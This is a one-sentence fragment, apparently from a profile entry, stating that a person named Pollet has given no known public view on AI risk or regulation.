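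Pollet has no known interview, panel appearance or post that gives a personal view of AI risk or regulation.
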